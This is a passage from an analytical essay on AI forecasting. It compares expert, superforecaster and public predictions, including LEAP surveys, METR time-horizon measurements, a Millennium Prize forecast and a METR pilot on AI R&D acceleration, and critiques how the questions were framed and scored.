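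The 3.1 hours could still be partly noise, because 80% horizons have been erratic from model to model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's older tasks. That is a ratio of almost 11, about twice the usual five. METR's measurements also stop being reliable at a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours at the usual ratio. The panel's forecasts were right at that limit.

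The trend lines predicted faster progress than the experts did, but none predicted 3.1 hours by early May, and the fastest gives only about 1.7 hours for that date. Another extrapolation that year, of the length of tasks that a model can do without reasoning in writing first, was also too slow. An analysis of data up to April 2026 had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

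METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so it had probably begun work on Mythos Preview by late April, while panelists were answering. They were therefore partly forecasting something that was already true but that nobody outside METR and Anthropic knew. An organiser could ask panelists to forecast the next published measurement separately, and tell them which finished models are still waiting to be tested.

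### A slowdown hidden in two answers

The institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's slowest trend line, extended from 1.5 hours, reaches eight hours in August 2027.

Together with the forecasts for the end of 2026, these dates imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, and the median expert expected that to take three to four years. That is at least 29 months per doubling, compared with about seven months for the rest of 2026. The superforecasters' medians also imply a slowdown, with each doubling taking between 10 and 20 months.

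Some experts may really have expected growth to stall, for example because of limits on money or chips. Others may have given a round year for a distant event without comparing it with their first answer. The medians are also hard to compare, since the person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. The seven-month pace agrees with METR's long-run trend, but this doesn't prove that panelists extrapolated that trend, because a mixture of fast and slow forecasts can have the same median. As with the XPT's training budgets, showing each panelist the growth rate their own answers imply would have exposed careless answers before the survey closed.

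Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts here, whereas experts expected faster progress in the XPT and on most earlier LEAP questions where the groups differed.

### The Riemann hypothesis arrives early

In the first three waves, the institute asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60%, a quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

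One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026. Under the wording that Murphy and colleagues report, the event has happened. A forecast of 60% earns a Brier score of 0.16, so the median expert did reasonably well by this measure. The quarter of experts who gave it less than a 30% chance score worse than 0.49.

The forecasts look worse on timing. If an expert gives an event a 60% chance of happening within about 15 years, with the same chance each year until it happens, the implied chance for the first 14 months is about 7%. Most experts probably thought later years were more likely, since they expected AI to improve, so their implied chance for 2026 would be even lower. On a question with one distant deadline, an expert who expected the proof in 2027 gets the same score as one who expected it in 2039. LEAP avoided this problem on some other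 questions by asking about several dates.

### How far opinions moved

In the eighth wave, nine months later, the institute repeated one of its first questions, about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Answers use the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is for the century (electricity), level 9 for the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 for the epoch (the rise of humans).

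The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times moved up, but not far. The table also shows the public.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one and 11% fell by more than one. These shifts mostly cancelled out, so the averages changed little. The most popular answer changed more noticeably. Among superforecasters, it went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

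Small changes are not necessarily a mistake. A panelist who already expected rapid progress in 2025 had no reason to change their forecast when it came. The question is about society in 2040, which depends on regulation and adoption as well as benchmark scores, and the strongest evidence of a speed-up appeared only in November 2026. However, the median expert had just been badly wrong about a coding benchmark, and experts' average probability of level 9 or 10 went from 32% in the first wave to 35% in the eighth. Massey and Wu's participants also changed their stated probabilities too little, in a game where the right answer was known.

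Surveys of AI researchers show larger shifts. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from about 2060 to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys.

These answers also depend on how the questions are framed. Framing the same milestone differently shifts the date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it moved in the year between the surveys. The 2023 medians for the two milestones are 69 years apart, even though the milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation consists of tasks. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date. Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models moved in the same direction, as did forecasts on the site Metaculus, where estimates for some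 definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from 50 years away to five.

They argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But the methods are only partly independent, because researchers, modellers and Metaculus users all see the same new AI models. Repeated revisions in one direction can also mean that forecasters are updating too slowly. If they used everything they knew, nobody could predict which way they would revise next. So when group after group revises towards earlier dates, each new forecast has probably still not moved far enough, although a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

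LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives before 2100, and gave an 80% chance that it will. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional, better than 90% of their peers, on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which falls about halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, so a modeller who entered 2050 as the panel's median would be about seven years too early.

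### A vote share reported as a probability

No outside body decides when AGI exists, so the institute asked how likely it was that most LEAP panelists would agree that it exists. An earlier question also relied on the panel's future opinion, and its results caused a dispute.

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Panelists then predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported the rapid figure as a probability, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to that description.

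Critics pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. One expert might think there is a 23% chance of an AI revolution so obvious that every panelist would choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that none would. Another might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%, but only the first sees any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description.

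The AGI question avoids this fault because it asks for the probability of a majority. One of the institute's researchers defended voting as a way to settle questions that have no outside answer, so that forecasters can still earn rewards for accuracy. However, panelists then have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

Critics also objected to the three descriptions. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make a cup of coffee. An expert who expected less than this had no lower option. The researcher replied that anyone expecting less would choose "slow" as the "best matching" description. Some panelists thought the slow future had already arrived, which suggests that the panel disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as what it would do by 2030.

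### Asking for the chance of acceleration

Most of these questions ask for a level or a date, so readers can't tell from the answers what a panelist believes about a regime change. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this directly in a pilot with 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025).

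The researchers defined acceleration using "effective compute", which combines larger training runs and better algorithms into one number. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

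The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the most likely source was better methods for improving a model after its initial training, and neither expected a sudden rise in physical compute.

Participants then estimated the same probability again, assuming that certain evidence had appeared. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, and most of the disagreement disappeared. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed their estimates little, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

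An organiser can check later whether panelists who see the evidence revise by the amount they promised, as with the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments agree in advance to reconsider their plans if, for example, AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

The pilot's question is still open. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but that covers only one company and measures benchmark scores, not effective compute. If the pace is twice the old one at the start of 2027 and rises steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times the old pace over those two years. The participants' probabilities were not obviously wrong, but the sample was tiny and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

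The superforecasters and experts also disagreed more about the consequences than about the acceleration. Both groups forecast four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly.

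Specialists who follow AI research did not foresee the speed-up well either. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for October was 1.9 times.
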